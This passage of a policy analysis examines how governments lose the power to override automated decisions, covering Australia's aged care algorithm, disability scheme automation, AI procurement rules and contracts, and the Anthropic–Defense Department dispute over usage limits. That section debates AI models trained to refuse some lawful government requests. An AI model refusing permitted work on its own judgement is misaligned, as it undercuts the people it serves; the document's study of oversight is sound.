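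Two explanations fit this evidence. Ministers may have decided in 2024 to allow no exceptions, and the department may have been slow to tell assessors. Pugh's answer supports this explanation. Or ministers may have approved an algorithm, officials may have written rules for it, and the department may have realised only in October 2025 that those rules left no room for an override. The October emails support this second explanation, because a department carrying out a clear 2024 decision would have had less need to work out so late which overrides were lawful.

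The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also supported the second explanation in October 2026. He wrote that the department had failed to grasp "key components" of its own legal framework and might still not understand them, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. If he is right, the department was poorly placed to explain the framework to ministers.

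The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* says released emails show that, three days before the system began, the department warned Sam Rae, the aged care minister, that assessors would have no power to override it. A campaign page is weak evidence, and even if this one is accurate, it concerns what Rae knew in late October 2025, long after the budget decision. Neither the released papers nor the Senate evidence shows what legal advice ministers received, or whether they understood that an assessor would have to accept a result she believed was wrong.

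In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care", a reference to Robodebt. He replied that the algorithm did not replace assessors' input, as reported in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026). His reply was correct about the input but did not address Ryan's question, which was about the result.

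### The case for a fixed formula

Pugh told senators the old system gave assessors so much discretion that people with similar needs got very different amounts of care, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at the highest of the four old levels, but up to 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion in unspent package funds.

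A formula gives the same result for the same answers and protects a limited budget. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. A generous assessor in one town could therefore lengthen the wait for people elsewhere. Rae said a general override would cost between $6 billion and $11 billion and add around five months to waiting times. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Caroline Egan, 2026) describes these claims as unsubstantiated.

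The gap between jurisdictions is good evidence of inconsistency, unless older people in some places needed much more care. The unspent money is weaker evidence that assessors were too generous, because a person may be unable to spend a package if no local provider has staff. Rae himself blamed providers' limited capacity when the government underspent by $1.4 billion in the year to June 2026.

Waiting times have fallen since the change. People with medium priority were waiting five to six months at the end of June 2026, down from eight to nine months, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies*. But the government also released 83,000 additional places in 2025–26, which would have shortened the queue with or without an override.

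The formula's results can only be as consistent as the answers that assessors enter. Two assessors may score the same person differently, and each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate. According to the analysis in the Hindustan Times, the designers also relied on experts' estimates of how much support a person with a given set of answers would need. A better method would have been to record which services people with different needs received, and then check how well those people did. If the experts' estimates were too low for people with dementia, for example, the formula would consistently underfund them.

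The department's strongest reply is that assessors still use clinical judgement when they answer the questions. But the Ombudsman found that the department had not checked that all assessors held the clinical qualifications it required, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. That finding also counts against letting every assessor overrule the result, because an assessor who lacks the training to answer the questions well can't safely do so.

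### Complaints and reviews

A person who disagrees with a classification can ask the department to reconsider it within 28 days. The department received 989 requests for review between November 2025 and early June 2026, roughly ten times as many per month as in 2024–25, when it received 170 in total under the old system. Liao gives the outcomes of the 606 requests the department had finished with by then, but the categories don't account for 65 of them.

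| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision confirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained | 65 |
| Total | 606 |

The department changed 22 per cent of all finished cases, or 59 per cent of those it is known to have confirmed or changed. By the earlier Senate hearing, it had finished 181 cases and changed 24, or 13 per cent. These figures do not measure the algorithm's error rate, because people seek a review when they already suspect a mistake, and many who receive too little may not know that they can ask for one or may be too ill to try.

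Reviews may also miss the cases that critics worry about most. If reviewers have to apply the same Rules, they can correct a wrong answer about a client's mobility but presumably cannot decide that the formula suits that client badly. An experienced nurse might therefore call some of the 92 confirmed decisions wrong.

The clearest sign of a design fault was the tool's repeated failure to recognise how urgent the cases of people with motor neurone disease were. These people can lose the ability to walk, speak or swallow within months. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for them. An override might have helped them while the government worked out a general solution. It would also have left a record of cases where assessors disagreed with the tool, so the department might have noticed the pattern sooner.

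Several people close to the reforms have objected. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, described her "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's advisory panel on aged care, compared it to Robodebt.

The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that the investigation did not test whether the clinical results were correct or how often people received wrong ones. Anderson's criticisms concerned the law, the lack of explanation and the testing. The trials the department had cited involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

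Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in an email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a regression equation is easy to follow for anyone who has it, but outsiders did not have this one. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson was unsure whether experts could use it to reproduce a result.

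### A bill and a referral route

In June 2026 Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman in the Senate, introduced a private senator's bill that would again let qualified assessors override the algorithm's result on clinical grounds. Decision notices would have to explain how the department had used the tool, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought the result was wrong could ask for a new assessment. The Senate passed the bill, with only the governing Labor Party opposed. Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives, where it shut down debate in August. Labor senator Anita Green argued that an "unfettered discretion" for assessors would risk unfairness and slow people's access to care.

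The government has offered two narrower changes. Delegates can already return a completed questionnaire to the assessor if they find a mistake in it. The government also plans a law that would let delegates refer unusual cases to the System Governor, the Act's title for the department's Secretary, who could then change the outcome. It expects this route to open in January 2027. Rae said the referral route would probably matter only for a small number of people whose needs the tool does not capture neatly.

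Referring even a small share of cases would create a lot of work for one office. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If delegates referred one in a hundred, the System Governor would receive more than 2,000 cases a year, or about eight every working day. Officials would have to decide most of them in the Secretary's name, without having met the client. A small central team might well be more consistent than assessors across the country, but it would be slower, and an assessor who had spent three hours with someone could convey what she had seen only in a written referral.

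The Ombudsman doubted that this route would be enough. Anderson recommended allowing delegates themselves to substitute a decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act. In November 2026 a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law, one of 19 recommendations in its interim report on Support at Home. Assessors still cannot change a home care class. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of 2027.

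Green's objection is a good argument against an unconditional override, but a much weaker one against an override that requires written reasons and a regular comparison of override rates between regions. Under the old system, the department could see that some places approved far more high-level packages than others, so it could presumably detect the same pattern in overrides. Experiments on human overrides can help to answer the separate question of whether assessors would improve on the algorithm's results.

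### Discretion by computer in disability insurance

A similar dispute has reached the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for Australians with significant and permanent disabilities. The scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a person's budget after a needs assessment, which critics call "robo-planning", according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. A 2026 bill on the scheme lets computers make decisions that involve discretion, evaluative judgement or a state of mind.

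Those three terms cover most of what people usually mean by judgement. A law gives discretion when it says an official "may" do something. It calls for evaluative judgement when someone has to weigh whether a standard is met, such as whether support is "reasonable and necessary". It refers to a state of mind when it requires the official to be "satisfied" of something before acting.

A rules-based program can do none of this in the ordinary sense, so somebody has to choose in advance which facts will replace the judgement. For example, an agency might be allowed to pay for a replacement wheelchair if it is satisfied that the cost is reasonable, and a programmer might write a rule that approves one only if the old chair is more than five years old. A woman whose three-year-old chair no longer fits her after surgery would be refused. Under a clause of this kind, the refusal can count as a lawful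 exercise of discretion even though nobody has considered her surgery.

The aged care rules kept human decision-makers but removed their discretion, while the disability clause in the bill lets a computer exercise the discretion that remains in the statute. On appeal, if the statute still uses the word "may", a human reviewer with the power to decide afresh can consider the woman's surgery and approve the chair. An aged care reviewer who agrees that a class is too low cannot change it unless one of the answers was wrong. Mistakes are therefore easier to correct under the disability design, provided that people know they need a human review and can get one quickly.

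### Legal authority as a safeguard

Governments ask for clauses like this because, without one, a computer's output may not legally be a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Federal Court considered a computer-generated letter that appeared to let a taxpayer settle a debt by paying a lump sum. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had made no decision to allow this, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The third judge dissented and thought the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to automation.

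The majority's view meant that the taxpayer could not rely on the letter, but it also gives legislatures some leverage. A department can buy software without asking Parliament, but it needs a statute if it wants a computer to exercise discretion safely. Legislators can then ask which decisions the department will automate, whether an official can substitute a different decision, and what the department will tell the people affected. The Australian Senate's Scrutiny of Bills Committee, which checks every bill for its effect on personal rights, has repeatedly questioned clauses that let computers exercise discretion. It can report its concerns and ask ministers for reasons, but it cannot block a bill.

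Parliament can lose this leverage by passing a broadly worded clause. If it authorises computers to make any decision under an Act, officials can later choose which decisions to automate and may never have to ask for permission again. A list of permitted decisions would preserve more control, because adding to it would require a new vote or at least a new legal instrument.

In aged care, criteria in the Rules removed the override. The Rules are secondary legislation, which members of Parliament do not debate line by line as they do a bill. A human signs the classification, so a law that applied only to decisions made by computers might not have covered it. To catch both cases, a scrutiny committee would need to ask whether any official will be able to depart from the calculated result, whoever formally makes the decision.

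The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations on automation in 2023. The first was that the government consider a consistent legal framework, under which people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain automated processes in plain language, and outside experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The second was that a separate body monitor and audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024. The Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the health department had complied with neither recommendation.

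Compliance would have helped older people challenge their results, but it would not have given assessors an override. A department could publish every equation, explain each decision clearly and submit to regular audits while still forbidding staff to correct results they knew were wrong. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) lists human oversight as a requirement alongside transparency and review. The promised framework could also require human oversight by allowing officials to substitute their own decision unless Parliament has expressly ruled this out. A minister who wanted a system without exceptions would then have to say so in a bill.

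### Who approved the loss and who suffered it

The people who approved the aged care design could have evaluated how it shifted power, because a lawyer could have read the draft Rules and told them whether an assessor could change the result. They were less able to judge whether the algorithm was accurate enough to work without an override, since Taylor Fry's review had not covered that and the trials had tested earlier versions.

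Most of the people who lost discretion had no part in approving its removal. Assessors and delegates learned the limits from a manual, and nobody consulted providers or consumer advocates before the override was removed. Ministers kept their change authority, since they can still propose changes to the law, as the planned referral route shows. The government says the removal was deliberate. If so, this is an ordinary case of senior people narrowing the discretion of junior ones.

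The Secretary's position is closer to self-displacement. The government says it needs new legislation before the System Governor can change an individual result, which suggests that the Secretary, who heads the department, currently lacks that power too. The department helped create the framework that has this effect and, according to the Ombudsman, did not understand it. But the released papers don't show what the Secretary approved or expected, or whether anyone in the department noticed that the Secretary would be unable to help a client if the formula produced a wrong result.

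Members of Parliament who vote on the disability clause can see that it lets computers exercise discretion, but they cannot evaluate tools that the agency has not built yet. That discretion belongs mainly to the agency's officials, so the legislators are mostly giving away the officials' power rather than their own. Given the clause's wording, it is hard to call this loss unintended.

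## What procurement review can catch

Governments buy much of their decision-making software instead of building it. US Senator Gary Peters said in 2023 that commercial vendors had supplied more than half of the AI tools in federal agencies. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers seven cities, five of which could not develop their own. The purchase is therefore often the best chance for officials to notice that a design removes one of their powers. Procurement review could have caught the invented minister's missing override, because her department had to write down what it wanted before a supplier could build it. It would not have caught the loss of power in Australian aged care, which came from the Rules.

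### From stated need to update

A purchase starts with a description of the need, and a vague description lets the vendor decide what the system will measure. For example, a court service may want to know who will commit another crime. Nobody can observe every crime, so vendors predict who will be arrested again, which also depends on where the police patrol. The minister's department asked for a system to replace the paperwork of its local offices, and under that description, a caseworker's decision to keep a payment going counted as paperwork to remove.

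The buyer invites vendors to bid against a list of requirements, and the vendor decides anything the list leaves out. Cities' lists usually cover security, ease of use and compatibility with existing software, but they rarely cover whether staff can change a result.

A procurement specialist in one city showed researchers how ten employees scored each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then chose three vendors for live demonstrations. If no criterion covers which powers the buyer keeps, a bid for a system that officials cannot override loses no points, and it may gain some by being cheaper.

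The contract determines what the buyer can demand later. One city struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract allowed five support calls. Vendors also kept some systems behind a paywall, so cities had to sign before they could use them. As a result, some cities learned only after a system had caused harm what they should have negotiated.

A vendor can set policy through a default setting. Amazon's face-matching product, Rekognition, reports a match when its confidence passes a threshold, which was 80 per cent unless the customer changed it. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police want but also wrongly matches more innocent people, so a department that keeps the default lets the vendor decide how many false matches are acceptable. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested the product at 80 per cent, it matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of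 arrests. Amazon's guide recommended 99 per cent for many police uses.

Updates can change software after the buyer approves it. Employees in several cities told Johnson and colleagues that vendors had added AI features to office software under existing contracts. They said they struggled to turn these features off because their cities depended on the software.

### Procurement as policy

In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that choices like these are often policy decisions, and that buying a system lets an agency avoid the process that policy normally requires. In US administrative law, an agency that makes a binding rule usually has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that a court can review. Contracts are exempt from the comment process, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge one. An agency can therefore buy a product that contains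 a rule without giving reasons for the rule or knowing it is there.

Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin court's use of it in his sentencing, partly because of how it might treat gender. The state said that COMPAS compared each offender with a group of the same gender. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case in 2017, the federal government's lawyer agreed that the use of gender raised a serious constitutional question. But he advised against hearing the case because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender", and the court declined it. Mulligan and Bamberger found no record that Wisconsin had ever considered how COMPAS should treat gender, and concluded that the state had left the choice to the vendor. The state had also not finished testing the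 tool on its own population, despite receiving a report that this was necessary.

Wisconsin's officials could not examine the method, which the vendor kept secret, but they could have asked how it treated gender before they signed the contract. Judges kept the power to sentence because they could depart from the score. The state gave up the choice of how its risk assessments treat men and women, apparently without meaning to. This comes close to unintended self-displacement, but it fits the definition only if the officials who bought COMPAS had the authority to make that choice themselves, which is unclear because the record is missing.

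Mulligan and Bamberger borrow two tests from the courts for deciding which settings deserve a public process. The first is whether a choice limits what the agency can decide later. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), a court held that a table converting offences and scores into months in prison needed public comment because it would strongly influence parole decisions. The second is whether the agency has chosen one number when the law would have allowed many. In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), the regulation required suitable fencing for dangerous animals, and an internal memorandum specified a height of eight feet. The court held that the department could not set the height by internal memorandum.

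The minister's rule passes both tests because it replaces her choice with an automatic cancellation, while a program that monitors the department's network for intruders would fail both.

Once an agency has identified such a setting, Mulligan and Bamberger want it to give reasons for its choice, with help from a central team of technical experts, and to publish an assessment of the system's likely effects. They also propose "contestable design", in which a system shows staff the settings that embody value judgements, makes them choose each setting instead of accepting a default, and lets them challenge a result within the system. HunchLab, a tool that predicts where crimes will happen, lets each community decide how much more weight to give to preventing a murder than a burglary.

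The design also has to direct attention to results that look normal. Mulligan and Bamberger cite research on radiologists who used software to read breast scans. The radiologists examined the scans the software marked as suspicious and caught many false alarms, but they rarely looked closely at scans it marked as normal, so almost all the cancers it missed went undetected.

Contestable design also needs limits. If every officer can adjust a face-matching threshold, whoever is logged in sets the policy instead of the vendor, and two police stations may treat the same photograph differently. A senior official should be responsible for the setting, and the system should record each change. An officer may also be able to see a rule without being able to override it.

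If an agency publishes a system's settings, fraudsters can stay just below the threshold for an investigation. The agency could instead publish who sets the threshold and why it exists, and give the number only to auditors.

### What city employees can refuse

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them from information technology or innovation departments. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, the sample leans towards large cities, and no vendors took part. The study is therefore better evidence of how purchases go wrong than of how often they do.

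The cities had a standard process that ran from a written request for proposals to a supervised contract, but employees often acquired AI outside it. They could buy cheap tools with a government payment card, sign up for free ones, accept donations or join a contract that another government had negotiated. One city's trial of generative AI cost $5. Spending limits exist because large purchases are usually riskier than small ones, but a free transcription service can expose residents' private information as easily as an expensive one. In one city, the IT department often learned of purchases below the limit only after colleagues had made them.

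Johnson and colleagues conclude that governments acquire most AI outside the formal procurement process. Their nineteen interviews cannot establish that proportion, but they show that a safeguard written only into formal tenders would miss many AI tools. Three of the cities studied had responded by creating a separate AI review, which could also cover free and cheap tools.

A review helps only if the reviewer can refuse the purchase. Rebecca (a pseudonym), a data and analytics chief, worked in a city where purchases needed approval from an AI review. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she turned the product down. Reviewers in other cities asked similar questions and got equally poor answers, but they had no power over the final decision, and many of those purchases went ahead.

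Vendors also refused to provide accuracy figures for different groups of people, to say whether they would train models on city data, or to let cities opt out of new features. They may sometimes have had good commercial reasons, and the study does not include their side. The study shows that a city has the most leverage before it depends on the product. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it disliked the AI notetaker, but cities found it much harder to give up software that their other systems depended on.

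### Purchasing rules in the United States and Canada

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda to federal agencies, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Both emphasize "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, benefits or safety. According to the National Law Review, M-25-21 requires safeguards for human intervention and a remedy or appeal for people affected by such decisions. Agencies must stop or pause high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum requirements. They can waive those requirements, but must publicly report and justify each waiver.

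*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) covers AI purchases from planning to closing the contract. Its wording is strongest on testing. Agencies must test proposed systems as far as practicable before choosing one, and contracts must let them keep testing afterwards with data the vendor can't see. Contracts must also protect agencies from dependence on one vendor, for example through rights to code or help with moving data.

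The memorandum's wording is weaker on changes to a system and on ending its use. It encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to restore the old version if the new one fails. It also asks agencies to consider requiring notice of new features, and to decide "where practicable" what would make them stop using a system. Restoring an earlier version would not have helped the minister, because the first version already had no override.

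In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the federal government's purchasing, added a contract clause for large language models. It took effect on 19 October as agency policy, with formal rulemaking to follow. The clause requires "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. An earlier draft did not include "commercially reasonable", a qualifier that lets a vendor argue that a control would cost too much. The vendor must also provide an audit trail that summarises the steps the system recorded.

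The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. But the government would still need another way to do the suspended model's work.

According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a contractor must give 30 days' notice of a material change, such as replacing the model. If the company behind the model decides to retire it, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor. Notice gives an agency time to prepare but no right to keep the version it approved. On exit, the contractor must help move government data in standard formats and then delete its copies, including custom versions of the model, unless the contracting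 officer directs otherwise. An agency that might want to go back to the old system should save what it needs before the contractor deletes it.

These rules might not cover the minister's system. The GSA clause covers language models, but her rules module only counts to three, and many lawyers would not call that AI. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids this problem because it covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including simple rules. Before using such a system, a federal department must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data, effects and safeguards. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels. At the top two, a human must make the final decision and the department must have a contingency plan in case the system is unavailable. The department must also keep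 the right to access and test proprietary software.

The department answers the questionnaire itself, so the result depends on its honesty and knowledge. Requiring a human to make the final decision also guarantees little if that person must accept the computer's result, as in Australian aged care. A better question would be whether that person may lawfully choose a different result and whether the system will apply it.

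Most of the evidence on compliance concerns documents. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office reported that 15 of the 20 agencies with an inventory of their AI systems had included incomplete or inaccurate information. For an earlier study, which Mulligan and Bamberger describe, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested records on six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied both the algorithm and details of its development, and most had no record of the problem the program was meant to solve. Both findings predate the 2025 memoranda, and neither study tested whether anyone could override or stop a system. But if agencies struggle to list their systems accurately, their written assurances that an override works deserve little confidence.

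### Anthropic and the US defence department

Suppliers insist on some of the limits on the systems agencies buy. In August 2025 the GSA added Anthropic's Claude models to the schedule agencies buy from, alongside products from Google and OpenAI, as FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported. Early in 2026 the Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on keeping exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. All federal agencies were then ordered to stop using the company's technology, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) records, and Anthropic sued.

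The department said it had no wish to use Claude for either purpose, but that the law, rather than a supplier, should set the limits on military action. Elected leaders answer for what the armed forces do. A company that can refuse a lawful order holds a veto that voters did not give it and cannot remove, and it might use that veto in the middle of an operation.

Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. It also argued that the law did not yet account for AI's ability to assemble a detailed picture of a person's life from records the government can legally buy. On this view, a company may decide what to sell, and a buyer that dislikes the terms can go elsewhere.

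A supplier that agrees to "lawful" use is accepting uses it can't foresee. The government's own lawyers usually make the first judgement about what the law allows, courts may review that judgement years later or never, and the law can change after both sides have signed. A department takes a similar risk if it agrees to whatever the supplier's usage policy says in future, because the supplier can rewrite the policy.

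In this dispute, the department's lawyers could read the restrictions and the department objected to them, so it was not giving up its powers unintentionally. A limit trained into the model is harder to find and remove. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of the purchasing clause, would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. But it would have exempted suppliers from having to retrain their models, so a refusal that came from training could have remained.

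The GSA withdrew from that broad licence in its June draft (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The final clause still overrides a contractor's commercial agreements where they conflict with it (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026).

Negotiating a contract can reveal disagreements about limits on military AI early, though it cannot settle who ought to set those limits. The parties could list forbidden uses before the award, require the supplier to give notice before it enforces a new restriction, and agree how long service continues during a dispute. A supplier might reasonably refuse to continue a use it considers dangerous, and the department would then know this before it depended on the product.

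### Terms that keep an agency's powers

Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, argues in Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* that before a system goes live, an agency should know who can stop it. He points out that contracts determine whether the agency gets the logs, notices and intervention rights that person needs. The federal terms are a useful start, but the minister would have needed more specific ones.

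| Power | US federal terms | Terms that would have helped the minister |
|---|---|---|
| Override | "Commercially reasonable" means of human intervention | A caseworker can continue a payment, and the payment module obeys before the next payment day |
| Stop | Suspend the model at any time | Suspend cancellations while other payments continue |
| Change | Notice of material changes | Urgent rule changes within two days at an agreed price, and no update without the department's consent |
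| Audit | The government's own tests and a summary of recorded steps | A monthly count of overrides requested, completed and refused |
| Exit | Data in standard formats, then deletion | The supplier hands over readable rules and keeps paying claimants until a replacement works |

All five terms cost money, and a department with a fixed budget may have to cut something else to pay for them. The price will probably be lower during the tender, when several suppliers are competing, than after the award, when only one can do the work. The department could ask bidders to price the override separately. A minister who saw "caseworker override: £300,000" in her papers might still decline to buy it, but she would know which power she was giving up.

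Removing a system can be expensive even with a good contract. When the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the GSA clause caps what the contractor owes for decommissioning costs at 25 per cent of the affected order. If removing a system bought on a $4 million order cost $1.5 million, the contractor would pay at most $1 million and the agency at least $500,000. That gives the agency a reason to keep a system it has good grounds to reject.

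Suppliers may also decide not to bid. Baker Botts, a law firm, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to vouch for the AI provider behind its product, even though it had accepted that provider's standard terms with a click and could not negotiate them. If only the largest firms can make such promises, strict procurement rules could leave agencies dependent on fewer suppliers.

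The GSA reduced this risk by narrowing the clause after industry objected, so that it no longer covers incidental uses. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents sellers, had proposed a similar exemption for AI embedded in ordinary tools or used in a supporting role, but not for systems that make decisions or directly produce what the government is buying. An agency could therefore demand a working override for decision-making systems without contradicting the sellers' proposal. The clause has been in force for less than two months, which is too short to show whether it has driven bidders away.

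A small city has less bargaining power than the federal government, but it can gain some by working with other governments. Several cities in the interview study had adapted standard questions and contract language from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. Joining another government's contract can also help if someone reads it first, because if the contract doesn't provide for an override, every city that joins will lack one too.

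The best-supported objection is that these terms become paperwork. The evidence includes the inaccurate inventories and the city reviewers who collected answers but could not act on them. More forms would probably make this worse. The department could instead withhold the final payment until one of its own caseworkers, without help from the supplier's engineers, had stopped a cancellation in the finished system and a test claimant had received the money. It could repeat the test after every update that affected payments. A supplier can write "human oversight supported" on a form even if the control doesn't exist, but the test would reveal a missing control because the claimant would not be paid.

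## Technical literacy and independent expertise

A department can insist on a working override only if somebody thinks to ask for one, can tell whether the system has it, and has no reason to hide the answer. Proposals to close the verification gap often group these needs as "building capacity", though each requires a different remedy. Training might have prompted the invented minister to ask who could change a result. A specialist on her staff could have read the specification and told her that nobody could. An outside reviewer could have checked the specialist's work, since the specialist might have been mistaken or reluctant to delay a project that senior colleagues wanted.

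### Training officials

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 February 2025. As enacted, it requires companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they can, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the people who operate those systems for them. This covers the minister's caseworkers more clearly than the minister, who approves the system but never uses it. Article 4 may not apply to her system at all, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules people wrote.

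In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this duty on organisations. Instead, the Commission and the member states would encourage training. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked for the original duty to stay. Neither version specifies what a trained person should be able to check, so a one-hour presentation about chatbots might satisfy both.

In the United States, the AI Training Act of 2022 requires the Office of Management and Budget to provide a training programme for federal purchasing staff and update it at least every two years. The training covers how AI works, its potential benefits to agencies, and risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The office must also measure participation and collect feedback, but neither would show whether the training changed purchasing decisions. A 2023 bill, the AI Leadership Training Act, would have extended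 training to federal managers, who are more likely to approve the systems, but the 118th Congress did not pass it.

Training can change officials' decisions. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Sultan Mehmood, Shaheen Naseer and Daniel Chen ran a randomised trial with deputy ministers in Pakistan. Some studied causal inference, the methods for working out what a policy has caused, while a comparison group studied a self-help book. The trained officials became willing to spend more on experimental evidence, and that evidence influenced their policy choices more. The course was demanding and taught one skill, unlike a general introduction to a technology.

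In a flight-simulation experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000), training about automation bias made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the computer, but no better at noticing a problem when the computer gave no warning. An official whose approval papers never mention an override also gets no warning, so general training in scepticism may not help her much. A short list of questions that her office asks about every proposal would probably help more.

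### Specialists on the payroll

In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study technologies that its members had to legislate on but could not judge for themselves. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. When a committee asked for a study, OTA staff assembled a panel that included people with opposing interests, sent drafts to outside reviewers, and then set out the options and their likely effects without recommending one. The office produced some 750 studies in about two decades.

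Some of this work dealt with problems like the minister's. In the 1980s OTA examined the Social Security Administration's plans to replace its computers, and supporters later credited the office with saving $368 million on that purchase. OTA's 1983 review of lie detectors found little scientific support for using them to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so.

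Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. The new Republican majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending before it cut anyone else's, and OTA cost a little over $20 million a year. Critics said its studies often arrived after the vote and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some conservatives also resented its criticism of President Reagan's missile defence plans. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman who had run a glass company, led an unsuccessful attempt to save OTA.

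The complaint about speed was fair, since a study could take two years. But a committee can wait two years for advice on a computer system that will run for twenty, and the delay was a reason to add a quicker service, which would have done less harm than losing the staff. Closing the office took no legal power from Congress, and everybody who voted could see what they were doing, so it was not a case of self-displacement. It did widen the verification gap for later votes. Congress never repealed the statute, so OTA still exists in law. Reviving it would take money and new staff, who would have to make up for about thirty years of lost experience.

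The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, took over part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and set up a science and technology team in 2019. GAO can demand records from agencies, so it is well suited to checking whether an override works in practice, but it usually audits a system only after an agency has bought it. In a 2019 review, the National Academy of Public Administration favoured strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service over recreating OTA. The House voted that year for $6 million to restart OTA, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* supports reviving OTA and proposes fellowships that place technical experts in Congress, training for lawmakers and judges, and more capacity for GAO to audit AI in national security.

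An in-house specialist can check only what she is shown. Australia's Robodebt scheme went ahead on a false assurance that bypassed lawyers who had already spotted the flaw.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had far more technical staff than most regulators when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

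US law lets the FAA delegate much of its checking to a manufacturer's own employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing selected and paid them, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff. In a 2020 timeline of the certification, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing ended up responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans, which set out how a manufacturer will show that each part of a design meets the rules.

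Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable part of the tail, to bring the nose down. Boeing first designed it for steep, fast turns that airline pilots rarely make. Flight tests then revealed a handling problem at low speed too, and Boeing approved a redesign in March 2016.

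| | Original MCAS | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | At high speed | At low speed too |
| What sets it off | A high nose angle and a high G-force | A high nose angle, from one sensor |
| Largest movement each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

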